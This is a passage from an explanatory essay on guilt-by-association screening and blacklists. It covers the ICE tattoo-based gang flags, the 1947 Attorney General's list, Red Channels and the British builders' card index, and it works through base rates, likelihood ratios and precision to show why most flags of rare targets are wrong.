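# Guilt-by-association screening: how blacklists and flags go wrong, for people and for AI models

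## What an association screen is and how its errors are counted

An association screen is a rule that flags someone or something because of its links rather than its own established conduct. The link may be to a group that a person joined, a country, a relative or a business partner. For an AI model, it may be to the older "parent" model that engineers modified to make it. A flag marks a case as suspect. A blacklist is a list of people or things barred from work, trade, travel or use, whether or not anyone checked them. Critics of such screens usually speak of guilt by association, while the people who run them speak of vetting or risk. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026), for instance, argues for "risk-based" vetting of staff at US AI laboratories. Both descriptions can fit the same screen, and which fits better depends on how strong the link is as evidence, who checked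 it, and how much harm a wrong flag or a missed case would cause.

Andry Hernández Romero, a Venezuelan makeup artist, came to a US border crossing in San Diego in 2024 for an asylum appointment, and officials asked him about his tattoos. He has a crown on each wrist, one next to the word "Mom" and the other next to "Dad", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Makeup artist is one of the US deportees sent from El Salvador* (2025). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) flagged him as a possible associate of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, because of those two tattoos. ICE gave no official records, intelligence from other agencies, or confirmation from police or prisons, Reason reported in *The Trump Administration Is Using Tattoos, Logos, and Clothes*. The government later deported him to a maximum-security prison in El Salvador, and he returned to Venezuela in July 2025.

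The officers were correct that he has the tattoos, but the flag is right only if he belonged to the gang. His lawyer says the crowns pay homage to the Three Kings festival of his home town.

The government's account of its vetting is much more favourable. In *Declaration of Robert L. Cerna* (2025), Cerna, an acting field office director at ICE, swore that personnel had "carefully vetted" each person removed as a gang member that March and had not relied on tattoos alone. He described men wanted abroad for kidnapping and murder, and others whom police had arrested alongside known members. Some of the flags may well have been right, but Cerna named none of the men, so his declaration cannot establish whether any particular man was correctly flagged.

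### A link as proof and a link as evidence

Guilt by association is a fallacy when someone treats a connection as proof, reasoning that because A is connected to B and B has some bad quality, A must have it too. The connection may be real, as Excelsior OWL's student writing guide *Guilt by Association Fallacy* notes in passing, but it doesn't prove that A shares the quality.

The same connection can support a sound inference when it is used as evidence. An essay from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, gives an example from the television series *The Sopranos*, whose gangsters gather at a strip bar. Accusing a customer of organised crime merely because he has some association with Tony Soprano is the fallacy. Suspecting him because, say, 68% of the regulars turn out to be criminals (an invented figure) is ordinary statistical reasoning, since the suspicion rests on a count of the regulars,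 even though the customer has done nothing different.

The Prindle Institute essay argues that Russian swimmers deserved a presumption of fairness when their Olympic rivals hinted at doping, because they had already had to show that they were not involved in doping before they could compete. Outside sport, too, a link is weaker evidence against someone who has already passed a competent check for what the link is supposed to indicate.

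The strength of a link as evidence depends on how common it is among people who have the property in question and among those who lack it. "Most Capacheros get crown tattoos", the head of the Three Kings celebrations in Capacho said in TAG24's *ICE deports makeup artist to El Salvador over crown tattoos*, and they often add the name of a parent. If he is right, a crown on a man from Capacho is close to worthless as a sign of gang membership, even if every member of the gang wears one. US border agents had noticed the same problem with other signs. In *Declaration of Oscar Sarabia Roman*, Sarabia Roman (2025), a lawyer for the deported men, gave the court a Border Patrol sheet from October 2023. It lists tattoos of trains, AK-47s and stars on the shoulders as possible indicators of gang membership, but includes a caution that Chicago Bulls clothing, clocks and roses are typical of Venezuelan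 culture and not definite signs of the gang.

### From an entry to a consequence

A screen can go wrong at five stages, though not every screen has all of them. Someone makes an entry, suspicion spreads from it along links, someone matches a person or a model to the entry, a consequence follows, and someone may or may not check. The form that US officers received in March 2025 for removals under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law of 1798, contains the whole sequence. (It came after the flag on Hernández Romero, so his case is not an example of its scoring.)

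The President made the entry when he proclaimed Tren de Aragua a hostile enemy. The Attorney General's memo, *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (Department of Justice, 2025), then supplied a points table, the "Alien Enemy Validation Guide". Part of the table extends suspicion from members to the people around them. An officer adds two points if a person lives with known members, two if the person appears in group photos with at least two of them, and two if the person is frequently seen under surveillance in the close company of members and leaders.

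Funding links can also put someone under suspicion. In The Vanguard USA's *DOT AI screens research grants for China, Russia links*, a US Transportation Department official described AI tools that trace the funding behind grant applicants, from a Silicon Valley investor to that investor's own backer in the Middle East or Malaysia and on to a Chinese bank.

In matching, an officer decides whether a person fits the entry. A tattoo "denoting membership/loyalty" and dress that indicates allegiance are each worth four points, but someone has to judge whether a particular crown tattoo or jersey is the gang's. With a list of names, the officer has to decide whether the traveller at the desk is the listed man or a namesake. With AI models, the question is whether a model derives from a listed one.

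A person who scores eight points is "validated" as a gang member. One tattoo, one group photo and a shared flat are enough to reach eight, although the officer must consult a supervisor and the agency's lawyers when every point comes from symbols and associations. A criminal conviction for gang-related activity is worth ten points, so the form counts proven conduct and mere association toward the same score. Validation leads to detention and removal from the United States, and the memo rules out any hearing, appeal or judicial review.

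That leaves the check. Verification means a check of the flagged case itself, with evidence independent of the link that raised the flag. Under the memo a supervisor has to approve each determination, and may ask for more information or an interview, but need not. A second signature under the same points is no verification in this sense. (An audit, in which someone other than the list's keeper reviews the entries, is a different exercise again.)

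In December 2025 a federal judge, James Boasberg, ruled that the government had denied due process to 137 of the deported men by giving them no proper chance to dispute the accusation. In February 2026 he ordered it to facilitate the return of those who had reached third countries and wished to contest the label, as CBS News reported in *Judge orders Trump administration to facilitate return of some Venezuelan migrants*. These rulings do not establish that the men were innocent, and the Department of Homeland Security stood by its accusations, according to NPR's *Federal judge orders return of Venezuelan migrants deported to El Salvador* (2026). In late September 2026, eighteen months after the flights, an appeals panel appeared split over the order, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court appears divided in case over Venezuelan migrants* (2026).

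### The four cells

To count a screen's errors, we need a population and a target, meaning a case that truly has the property the screen is meant to detect. Suppose a government screens 10,000 employees for spies, meaning people who have passed secrets to a foreign state, and ten of those employees are spies. The screen flags 80% of the spies and 5% of everyone else. These numbers are made up, but they don't assume an unusually inaccurate screen.

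| | Spies (targets) | Others (non-targets) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | about 500 | about 508 |
| Not flagged | 2 | about 9,490 | about 9,492 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Every measure that matters here comes from those cells.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of targets in the screened population | 10 ÷ 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | share of targets that the screen flags | 8 ÷ 10 | 80% |
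| False-positive rate | share of non-targets that the screen flags | 500 ÷ 9,990 | 5% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | share of flags that are right | 8 ÷ 508 | 1.6% |
| Likelihood ratio | sensitivity divided by false-positive rate | 80% ÷ 5% | 16 |

In this example, the false-positive rate is 5%, but about 98% of the flags are wrong. These percentages are easy to confuse, but they have different denominators. The 5% is the share of the 9,990 innocent employees who are flagged, while the 98% is the share of the 508 flagged employees who are innocent. Innocent employees outnumber spies by 999 to one, so even a small percentage of them is far more people than the spies who are flagged.

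Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* describes how Welsh police ran facial-recognition software over about 170,000 fans at a football final in Cardiff in 2017. The software produced 2,470 flags, of which 2,297 were wrong. It matched faces rather than associations, but the errors are counted the same way. The wrong flags made up 93% of all flags, though they fell on only about 1.4% of the crowd. Nobody can calculate the software's sensitivity without also knowing how many wanted people walked past the cameras unflagged.

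The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a flag points to a target. The imaginary spy screen has a ratio of 16, so a spy is sixteen times as likely to be flagged as a colleague who is not a spy. At a ratio of 1, a flag carries no information, which would be roughly true of a crown tattoo if it were as common in Capacho as in the gang. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) gives ratios of roughly 2 to 6 for the tools that US courts use to predict violent re-offending, so the spy screen is good by comparison. A flag from it raises the chance that an employee is a spy from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 63, which is real evidence but far from proof. Precision depends on the base rate as well as the likelihood ratio, by a formula that Pollanen derives from Bayes' theorem.

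Overall accuracy, a figure that vendors and officials like to quote, can be misleading. This screen sorts about 95% of the employees correctly, so a vendor could advertise it as "95% accurate". A screen that flagged nobody would be 99.9% accurate but would catch no spies.

Whether 500 wrong flags are too many depends on what happens next. If a flag leads only to a competent and discreet second look, the screen is useful because it has narrowed the field from 10,000 people to 508, including eight of the ten spies. Most fire alarms are false too, as Scientific American points out, and people put up with them because a false alarm is a small nuisance compared with a fire. But if a flag ends an employee's career, the screen is a disaster for about 500 innocent people.

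The two missed spies also count as errors, and their colleagues may trust them more after a clear result. The eight who are flagged may still not be caught, because whoever follows up has to find them among hundreds of false leads. Experts in Sternstein (2026), *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*, say that confusion may mask real espionage if software misunderstands research partnerships and no human has the final judgement.

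### When nobody has defined the target

The table works only if someone could, with enough effort, sort the 10,000 employees into its two columns. That is possible in principle for spying, because a person either passed secrets or did not. "Disloyal" and "risky" may not refer to any such fact. One official may mean by "disloyal" that an employee broke an oath, another that he reads the wrong newspapers, and a third may mean nothing that evidence could confirm or refute. If there is no fact to sort employees by, the screen has no false-positive rate or precision. It still produces flags, and critics can object to the vagueness, but neither they nor the screen's defenders can say how many flags are wrong.

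Even when a screen predicts something that can be checked, its evaluators must choose which outcome to count. By Pollanen's figures, police in most parts of the US re-arrest 2–5% of defendants for a violent felony before trial. The figure for re-arrest of any kind is 20–30%. A tool can therefore look far more precise if its evaluators count any re-arrest without saying so. Re-arrest is also only a proxy for re-offending, and Pollanen concedes that it may partly reflect how closely the police watch someone.

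In the Alien Enemies memo, the Attorney General defined the enemy as a member of Tren de Aragua "as determined by reference to" the points form, rather than treating gang membership as a fact independent of the form. Taken literally, this definition makes a false positive impossible, because the form both flags a person and determines whether the flag is correct. A low score does not clear a person either. Under a footnote, five points or fewer is "not a finding" that the person is not an Alien Enemy, and officers may return to the case whenever they receive new information.

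Cerna's declaration has a related problem. It cites arrests and convictions as signs of danger, yet many of the deported men had no criminal record in the United States. Cerna explained that they had not been there long, and a clean record is weak evidence that a recent arrival is harmless. But he went further and swore that "the lack of specific information about each individual actually highlights the risk they pose".

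Finding information about a man and finding none cannot both be evidence that he is dangerous. Before anyone looks him up, the probability that he is dangerous is the average of the probabilities given each result, weighted by how likely each result is. If one result raises the probability, the other must lower it. Cerna could reply that he was taking membership as settled and meant only how dangerous a member is. But the same problem would then apply to "risk", since he didn't say what finding would count against it.

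Errors in predictions are also hard to count, even when the target is clear. If the target is "will pass secrets if hired", the employer can learn the answer only for people it hires. It can't tell whether it was right to reject the others, and their later good behaviour elsewhere proves little about what they would have done in the job.

Some restrictions by association do not accuse anyone of wrongdoing. China now requires the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives to get approval before they travel abroad, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). An official can make an error by misidentifying a spouse or child, but no other errors can be counted until the government says what it expects the relatives to do. If the worry is that a family abroad makes it easier for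 an engineer to leave with company secrets, one could at least compare how often engineers have done so when their families were abroad and when their families stayed at home.

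## How names enter a list unchecked: loyalty boards, Red Channels and the builders' blacklist

In 1942 the US Attorney General, Francis Biddle, and an interdepartmental committee secretly drew up a list of 47 organisations. Membership in any of them flagged anyone who held or wanted a federal job. Five years later the Justice Department copied all 47 onto a new, published list without first reviewing the old decisions. The department could find only incomplete files, or none, for many of the supposedly Fascist groups, and in 1952 the head of its Criminal Division wrote that the original basis for listing them was "unknown". Goldstein (2006) reconstructed this history in *Prelude to McCarthyism*, largely from government records he obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

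People who use a list tend to assume somebody checked each entry before adding it. That assumption was often wrong for the Attorney General's list, a booklet called *Red Channels* that American broadcasters used in the 1950s, and a card index of British building workers that a regulator seized in 2009.

### The Attorney General's list

In March 1947 President Harry Truman signed Executive Order 9835, which set up a loyalty programme for the federal government's roughly two million civilian employees and everyone who applied to join them. Departments had to send the FBI the names of all their employees, which it checked against its files. For applicants, investigators also had to consult local police, schools, former employers and the files of the House Committee on Un-American Activities, a congressional committee that hunted for subversion. Any derogatory information about an applicant's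 loyalty led to a full field investigation.

A department could dismiss someone if there were "reasonable grounds" to believe that the person was disloyal. Truman did not define disloyalty, but he listed conduct and associations that could count toward it. The list began with sabotage and espionage and ended with "membership in, affiliation with or sympathetic association with" any group that the Attorney General designated as, among other things, totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive. Someone who never joined a listed charity but gave it money or went to its dinners could be considered to have a "sympathetic association" with it.

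Truman also ordered a central index of everyone whom any agency had investigated for loyalty since September 1939. Each entry had to include the person's name, identifying details and the investigating agency. The order did not require the index to record how the investigation ended.

Thirty-three Justice Department lawyers worked on the list of organisations between 19 September and 31 October 1947, some through weekends, and the department considered 449 groups. If they did the whole job in those six weeks, each lawyer judged two or three groups a week. They had no settled definition of what they were looking for. One draft standard would have covered any group "closely cooperating with" a subversive organisation, so one listing could justify another. In a memo they did not want published, two officials wrote that the criteria were supposed to be "elastic and flexible" and did not depend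 on specific harmful deeds. Goldstein found no evidence that the department ever adopted these criteria or any others.

The department gave the groups no hearing, and surviving files show why. Aides to FBI director J. Edgar Hoover arranged for Attorney General Tom Clark to be warned that if he granted hearings he "probably would not have time for any list" and would face lawsuits and abuse. Clark came to agree. In 1961, by then a Supreme Court justice, he told law students that the groups would have contested the list for so long that it would never have come out, but that perhaps he should have given them hearings anyway.

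The Justice Department published the first list, of 93 organisations, in December 1947. Many were already defunct, and the stigma soon caused most of the others to close, according to Schrecker's *The Attorney General's List of Totalitarian, Fascist, Communist, Subversive, and Other Organizations* (1994). Later additions brought the total to almost 300, according to History News Network's *The Attorney General's List of Subversive Organizations*.

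Officials at first planned to keep the list secret, partly because they feared the groups would change their names. Liberals pressed for publication. The American Civil Liberties Union wanted people to know which groups they might lose a job over, and The Washington Post wanted the public to judge the list for itself.

But once the list was public, anyone could use it. State governments, defence contractors and hotels used it, as did the State Department when it issued passports. The Harvard Crimson's *Phantom Scroll*, from 1953, describes a student who encountered the list when he applied for a summer job driving a truck for an ice company. According to Dissent's *First Hearing on "Subversive List"*, the armed forces denied honourable discharges to people with excellent records solely because they had belonged to listed groups before they enlisted or were drafted. Unlike the ice company,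 a loyalty board had to consider "all the evidence" about an employee.

### What an accused employee could answer

A federal employee facing dismissal had more protection than a listed group. He could demand written charges, bring a lawyer and witnesses before a loyalty board of at least three officials, and appeal the decision. The final appeal was to a Loyalty Review Board, which advised the department. These rights helped A. L. Drayton, who belonged to the International Workers Order, a listed insurance society. He lost his loyalty case but won on appeal and returned to work, though the society stayed on the list.

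Boards and employees had much more trouble testing what informants had told the FBI. An investigating agency could withhold an informant's name if it declared in writing that secrecy was essential and gave the department enough information to judge the informant's reliability. In practice, Goldstein writes, employees usually received extremely vague charges and did not learn who had accused them. Without a name, an employee couldn't point out that the accuser held a grudge or had mistaken him for someone else.

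In 1951 the Supreme Court split four to four on whether the government could dismiss people on the word of accusers they could not confront, as TIME's *The Supreme Court* recalled when the question came up again a few years later. The tie left the lower court's ruling for the government in force. Two days before the decision, Truman's *Executive Order 10241* (1951) had made dismissal easier. A board now needed only "a reasonable doubt" about an employee's loyalty, rather than grounds to believe that he was disloyal. An anonymous report could create that doubt, so the employee might have to dispel a suspicion without knowing its source.

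The programme checked more than three million people and dismissed just over 300, or about one in 10,000. Thousands more resigned while it was running. Totals differ with the closing date and with whether the count includes rejected applicants. These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody independently established how many of the 300 were disloyal. The resignations are even harder to interpret, because some people may have had something to hide, while others may have been unable to afford a lawyer or unwilling to spend a year defending their friendships.

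On the day of the four-to-four split, three listed groups won a partial victory in *Joint Anti-Fascist Refugee Committee v. McGrath* (1951). They had complained that the Attorney General labelled them Communist without notice, evidence or a hearing. The refugee committee had spent more than $1 million on relief for refugees from Franco's Spain. It said that donors had stopped giving and hall owners had refused to rent to it.

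The government moved to dismiss the suits but did not dispute the groups' descriptions of themselves. Justice Harold Burton thought this amounted to claiming a power to list any organisation, and compared it to listing the American Red Cross. The justices ruled against the government five to three, with Clark taking no part, and sent the cases back to the lower court. They faulted the process, but Burton added that they had not decided whether the groups were communist, so the ruling is not evidence that the entries were false.

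Even a correct entry for a group could be weak evidence about its members. Communists led the International Workers Order, another of the three, but it also sold life insurance to its 185,000 members. The entire Communist Party had about 84,000 members in 1947, according to *Counterattack*, an anti-Communist newsletter quoted in Cogley's *Report on Blacklisting* (1956). The newsletter's editors had no reason to make the party look small. Even if every party member had belonged to the order, more than half of the order's members would have been outside the party.

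### Red Channels

*Red Channels*, a one-dollar booklet published in June 1950, named 151 people in radio and television and listed the supposed Communist causes each had supported. Three former FBI agents had founded its publisher, American Business Consultants, which also published *Counterattack*. PBS describes Vincent Hartnett, who wrote the introduction, as a former military intelligence officer and aspiring radio writer who became an FBI informant. Networks, sponsors and advertising agencies consulted the booklet so often that people in the business called it "the Bible of Madison Avenue".

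A typical entry began when an organisation printed a performer's name on its letterhead or on the programme for a rally. A legislative committee copied the name into a report, *Red Channels* reprinted it from the report, and a sponsor read it. Cogley, a journalist commissioned by a civil-liberties foundation to study the industry, found that nearly all the official documents in this chain were lists that Communists themselves had compiled. No hearing had established whether the performers had agreed to the use of their names.

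Hartnett later argued that the "basic issue" with a similar list was whether it was accurate, by which he seems to have meant that it matched its sources. *Red Channels* did well by that standard, as Cogley found only slight copying errors. But an entry copied correctly from a false letterhead was still false. The compilers protected themselves with a disclaimer that the listed activities might have been innocent of subversive intent, which made it almost impossible for anyone in the booklet to win damages. They listed five people on the basis of a single affiliation each.

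The pianist Hazel Scott had nine entries in Red Channels. She was married to a congressman, which got her a chance to answer them under oath before the House committee. She testified that she had refused to join three of the groups and had never heard of two others. Another entry listed her as guest of honour at a dinner that she had neither attended nor known about. The other three had some basis. She had made one appearance on her employer's orders, and had played for what she thought were orphaned children until she found out otherwise. She had also played a benefit for a group that later merged with a disreputable one, which was still using her name three years later.

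Four of Scott's nine entries rested on the committee's own document, "Appendix IX". Committee members asked whether *Red Channels* had cited it correctly but showed no interest in whether the document was right. Nobody tested Scott's own account either, although the committee members who heard it were best placed to do so.

*Counterattack* could also have asked the people it named. It finally did so in 1954, after its editors saw a letterhead of the Joint Anti-Fascist Refugee Committee with 100 sponsors, some of whom seemed out of place. They wrote to Scott, the composer Leonard Bernstein, the violinist Yehudi Menuhin and several others. Everyone who replied either denied having given permission or had good evidence of having asked the committee to remove their name, in some cases as far back as 1948. The same committee was among the nine affiliations that *Red Channels* had held against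 Scott four years earlier. A few letters could therefore have exposed some of the wrong entries before publication. The replies don't show that most names on such letterheads were unauthorised, because the editors had picked out the least likely sponsors.

### How sponsors used it and how people got cleared

*The Judges and the Judged* (Miller, 1952) reports that General Foods dropped the actress Jean Muir from a television comedy, *The Aldrich Family*, in the autumn of 1950 because her name was in *Red Channels*. Some protesters had threatened to boycott the company if she appeared, and others threatened to do so if it fired her. According to Cogley, companies then began secretly checking performers before hiring them, to avoid both appearances that would anger anti-Communist groups and dismissals that would anger liberals. Some advertising agencies appointed "security officers", while others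 paid outside consultants, including Hartnett and the publishers of *Counterattack*.

A network could refuse to act on a listing alone. When an official of the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, attacked the entertainer Gypsy Rose Lee over four citations in *Red Channels*, the president of the ABC network, Robert Kintner, asked him for proof that she was a Communist. The official could only cite *Red Channels* again, and the matter ended there. Lee had meanwhile compiled a list of about 300 benefit performances that the booklet had left out. Someone who performs at that many benefits will probably appear at a few for dubious causes, whatever her politics.

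Most people on the list had to clear themselves. The actor Roger De Koven had one citation, for taking part in a peace conference in New York. He met the editors, impressed them with his sincerity, and signed a statement that he had no sympathy with Communism and had not known who was behind the conference. The singer Harry Belafonte faced four charges in *Counterattack* in 1954. He denied having sung for a union, and the only evidence that he had was a notice in the union's paper. He disproved a second charge with a press cutting from the time. The other two were true. *Counterattack* printed his answers without apologising, and its editors repeated their rule that people associated with Communist fronts had to clear themselves and nobody could do it for them.

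Belafonte knew what the charges against him were, but an actor whom an agency had quietly passed over might not know that there were any.

One case did reach a jury. John Henry Faulk, a CBS radio host, won office in his performers' union in 1955 on a slate that opposed blacklisting. AWARE, Inc., a group that Broadcast 41's *Red Channels* traces to Hartnett and a supermarket owner, answered with a bulletin linking him to Communist causes. Faulk lost sponsors and then his programme. He sued AWARE, Hartnett and Laurence Johnson, a Syracuse grocer who had pressed companies to drop listed performers. The case took six years to reach trial, where Hartnett had to defend his charges under cross-examination. In 1962, when Faulk had been out of broadcasting for years, the jury awarded him $3.5 million, which an appeal court cut to $550,000.

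### The builders' card index

British construction firms kept their blacklist secret for much longer. The Consulting Association, a small office in Droitwich in the English Midlands, held cards on about 3,200 people for more than 40 companies, including Sir Robert McAlpine, Balfour Beatty and Skanska. Its manager, Ian Kerr, had done similar work for the Economic League, which collected files on suspected left-wingers. He started the association in 1993, with money from McAlpine, as the League was collapsing.

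The member firms supplied the entries, paid for the service and used the results. When a manager told Kerr that a man had complained about safety, led a strike or served as a shop steward (a union's representative on the site), Kerr noted it on the man's card. He also filed newspaper cuttings. Firms that were hiring sent him applicants' names and paid about £2 for each check, on top of an annual subscription of about £3,000. If Kerr found a card, he passed on its contents. The applicant usually learned only that there was no work for him.

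One card described its subject as an "ex-shop steward, definite problem" and another as "Irish ex-Army, bad egg". Nobody could verify "bad egg", because the writer had not said what the man did. It is easy to verify that someone was a shop steward, but being one is lawful, so many cards were objectionable even if every word on them was true.

In February 2009 the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, raided the office and took the card index. Workers could then ask the regulator whether they had a card, and some found an explanation for years of unemployment. A court fined Kerr £5,000, but only for failing to register as a holder of personal data. In 2010 the government brought in regulations against blacklisting trade unionists. In 2016 the largest firms apologised in the High Court and settled with more than 700 workers, many of whom received between £25,000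 and £200,000. Because the firms settled before trial, no court ruled on how many of the cards were accurate.

### Why nobody checked

The simplest explanation is that checking cost the list's users money and saved them very little. Suppose that a building firm receives an application from a man with a card. It can reject him and take the next applicant, at a cost *r* for the extra trouble. Or it can spend *c* on finding out whether the card is true, and hire him if it isn't. Assume that the inquiry always gets the right answer, and that the card is true with probability *p*. Rejecting him costs *r*. Inquiring costs *c*, plus *r* again if the card turns out to be true. The firm therefore saves money by inquiring only if

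*c* < (1 − *p*) × *r*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that finding another worker costs £50, an inquiry costs £200, and only one card in ten is true. The right-hand side is then £45, so the firm will not inquire, even though it knows that nine cards in ten are false. The rejected man may lose £20,000 in wages, but the formula leaves out his loss. If the firm had to pay the lost wages of everyone it wrongly rejected, it would spend up to about £18,000 on an inquiry. A damages award like Faulk's works in this way, but only for people who discover the list, can afford a lawyer and survive until the verdict.

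The keeper of a list has similar incentives. Clients will blame the keeper if they hire a troublemaker it cleared, but workers who lose jobs because of false entries are not its clients. Keepers may also earn money from suspicion. American Business Consultants published accusations and sold companies special reports, at prices from $5 to five figures.

Officials were under pressure from voters rather than customers. Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1946 after a campaign about Communists in government, and two weeks later Truman announced the commission that designed his loyalty programme. He wrote privately that the country was "perfectly safe so far as Communism is concerned". His adviser Clark Clifford later said that his own greatest regret from his time in government was not doing more to kill the programme.

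Clark told the commission that only about two dozen Communists worked for the federal government, but that "even one disloyal person" was a serious threat. With so few Communists among two million employees, most flags were likely to be wrong. By Clark's reasoning, however, the risk of missing a single case justified the whole programme, no matter how many people it wrongly flagged.

Secrecy then hid mistakes from the people most likely to notice them. A worker can often disprove a false card in five minutes by showing that he was on another site that week, but only if he knows the card exists. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in *McGrath* that "secrecy is not congenial to truth-seeking". Publication was not enough by itself, because someone must also be responsible for making corrections. Scott could read every charge against her and answer it under oath, and the committee still saw no reason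 to correct its document.

### The case for the screens, and the spies they found

Defenders of the loyalty programme were right that Soviet spies had worked in the US government. The best evidence comes from Venona, a secret US Army project that began in 1943 and decrypted some of the Soviet intelligence services' cables. The government released the decrypts in 1995. Historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr counted 349 people in the United States, some known only by cover names, who had covert ties to Soviet intelligence. The 349 included officials in Washington and scientists who worked on the atomic bomb.

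The link to the Communist Party was real evidence, too, because Soviet officers recruited heavily among its members and sympathisers. The party had about 84,000 members among roughly 95 million American adults. If half of the 349 belonged to it, membership would have been more than 500 times as common among spies as among everyone else. Few association screens come close to that likelihood ratio. Yet only about one party member in 480 would have been a spy.

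The government also had respectable reasons for hiding evidence from the accused. It could not produce a Venona decrypt at a hearing without revealing to Moscow that its codes were being broken, and an FBI informant inside the Communist Party could no longer inform once he had testified. Refusing someone a sensitive job also arguably requires less proof than sending him to prison. Justice William Douglas, who voted for the listed groups in *McGrath* and complained that "subversive" could mean almost anything, wrote in the same opinion that he did not doubt the need for strong measures against infiltrators. Herbert Brownell, the Attorney General from 1953 to 1957, told an interviewer for the National Security Archive that the liberal press had argued "quite effectively" that the domestic threat was too small to justify such measures. He thought his side had eventually persuaded its critics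 that there was a proper line to draw.

The blacklisters in broadcasting had a weaker case, but it had some basis. Cogley found that Communists had considerable influence over certain radio shows before 1949, and that on those shows their friends found work easily while their enemies were often left out. He found much less evidence to support the fear of sabotage. *Counterattack* had warned that an engineer, a director and a speaker at a microphone could reach 90 million people in an emergency. This was a reason to vet people who controlled transmitters, but it hardly justified keeping a pianist off the air.

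These arguments justify some screening of people in sensitive posts. They give much less support for using "sympathetic association" as a criterion, since a donation to a refugee charity is far weaker evidence than a party card. They also give no reason to investigate a janitor or an ice-truck driver.

The loyalty programme seems to have found no spies in its first three years. Seth Richardson, who chaired the Loyalty Review Board, told a Senate subcommittee in 1950 that the FBI's investigations under the programme had not turned up a single case of espionage. That is a poor result, but it doesn't prove that the rules could never have caught a spy. Elizabeth Bentley, a courier for Soviet intelligence, had gone to the FBI in 1945 and named dozens of sources, many of whom had left the government before the programme began. The programme may also have deterred people from applying, which wouldn't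 show up in a count of dismissals.

Earlier screens based on association had flagged at least two real spies. In 1942 military investigators reported that Nathan Gregory Silvermaster, a government economist, was a Communist. Senior officials vouched for him, and he stayed in government and went on running one of the largest Soviet spy rings in Washington. The Army dismissed Julius Rosenberg from a civilian job in 1945 for belonging to the party, without knowing that he had been passing military secrets to the Soviet Union for more than two years. The investigators had no evidence to distinguish either man from the thousands of party members who were not spies. The FBI identified both as spies only later, Silvermaster through Bentley and Rosenberg through a chain of confessions.

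Judith Coplon was a spy working in the Justice Department when it published the Attorney General's list. The FBI identified her from Venona decrypts about a year later, and in March 1949 agents arrested her in New York with department documents in her handbag.

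## Why rare targets make most flags wrong

Only about one Communist Party member in 480 had covert ties to Soviet intelligence, even if half of everyone with such ties belonged to the party. This is because only about one American adult in 272,000 had such ties. Multiplying that rate by the likelihood ratio of party membership, about 566, gives one in 480.

This multiplication is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, and it works for any screen. It is simplest with odds, meaning the number of targets for each non-target. Write π for the base rate, *s* for the sensitivity, *q* for the false-positive rate and *N* for the number of people screened. The screen flags *s*π*N* targets and *q*(1 − π)*N* non-targets. Dividing the first number by the second gives

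odds that a flag is right = (*s* / *q*) × (π / (1 − π)).

The fraction *s* / *q* is the likelihood ratio, LR for short, and π / (1 − π) is the odds that someone was a target before anybody screened him. Turning the odds into a precision gives

precision = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) × (1 / LR)).

The imaginary screen of 10,000 employees has a likelihood ratio of 16 and 999 other employees for each spy. The formula therefore gives 1 ÷ (1 + 999 ÷ 16), or about 1.6%, the same result as counting the flags.

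An agency can also start from the precision it wants. If it wants at least a share α of its flags to be right, it needs

LR ≥ (α / (1 − α)) × ((1 − π) / π).

Pollanen calls this the "likelihood ratio wall" and calculates the ratio needed at base rates from 10% down to 1%. The last column below applies the same formula to a base rate of one target in 1,000.

| Precision wanted | LR needed at a 10% base rate | at 5% | at 3% | at 2% | at 1% | at 0.1% |
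|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 6.3 | 10.8 | 16.3 | 33 | 333 |
| 50% | 9 | 19 | 32.3 | 49 | 99 | 999 |
| 75% | 27 | 57 | 97 | 147 | 297 | 2,997 |
| 90% | 81 | 171 | 291 | 441 | 891 | 8,991 |

For half of all flags to be right, the likelihood ratio must equal the number of non-targets per target, which is 99 at a base rate of 1%.

Pollanen applied the formula to public records of 4,743 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a risk tool called COMPAS had scored. The tool's "high risk" flag for violence had a likelihood ratio of 4.3. Under a broad definition of violent re-offending, 17.3% of the defendants re-offended, and 47% of the flags were right. If the flag kept the same ratio in a place where only 3% re-offended violently, 12% of the flags would be right.

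Defenders of such tools can object that the true base rate is higher than the records suggest, because judges lock up the most dangerous defendants before anyone can see what they would have done. Pollanen grants this possibility but notes that doubling the rate from 3% to 6% would still leave the required ratio at about 16. The objection is stronger when the targets are spies, since an agency knows only about the spies it has caught. If the 10,000 employees included 100 spies instead of ten, the imaginary screen's precision would be 14%.

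Some screens are accurate enough to work even when targets are rare. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) puts the chance that a standard DNA profile matches an innocent person by coincidence at about one in a trillion or less. Police who search a million profiles will almost never find a chance match, so a match is powerful evidence even if only one person in the million left the sample. A false match is much more likely to come from a mislabelled sample than from coincidence. Tattoos, donations and foreign relatives have far lower likelihood ratios than a DNA match.

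### Rescaling a score

When a risk score performs poorly, its makers often recalibrate it. If only 12% of people who score 8 out of 10 turn out to be dangerous, they replace the 8 with "12%". This makes the score less misleading, and a judge who reads "12%" may well decide differently from one who reads "8 out of 10".

But recalibration doesn't make the score better at separating targets from other people, because it leaves everyone in the same order. Suppose recalibration turns a score of 8 into 12%. An agency that used to flag everyone at 8 or more and now flags everyone at 12% or more will flag the same people, including the same innocent ones, so sensitivity, the false-positive rate and their ratio all stay the same. Pollanen proves this for every rescaling in which a higher old score always becomes a higher new score.

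To get a better likelihood ratio, the agency needs new information about the people it screens, or it must move the threshold.

### The polygraph at two thresholds

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) shows what can go wrong when screeners move the threshold. A committee of scientists wrote it after reviewing the evidence on polygraph tests, which the US Department of Energy was using to screen employees at its nuclear weapons laboratories. A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The test is meant to detect lying rather than links, but its errors add up in the same way as those of guilt-by-association screening.

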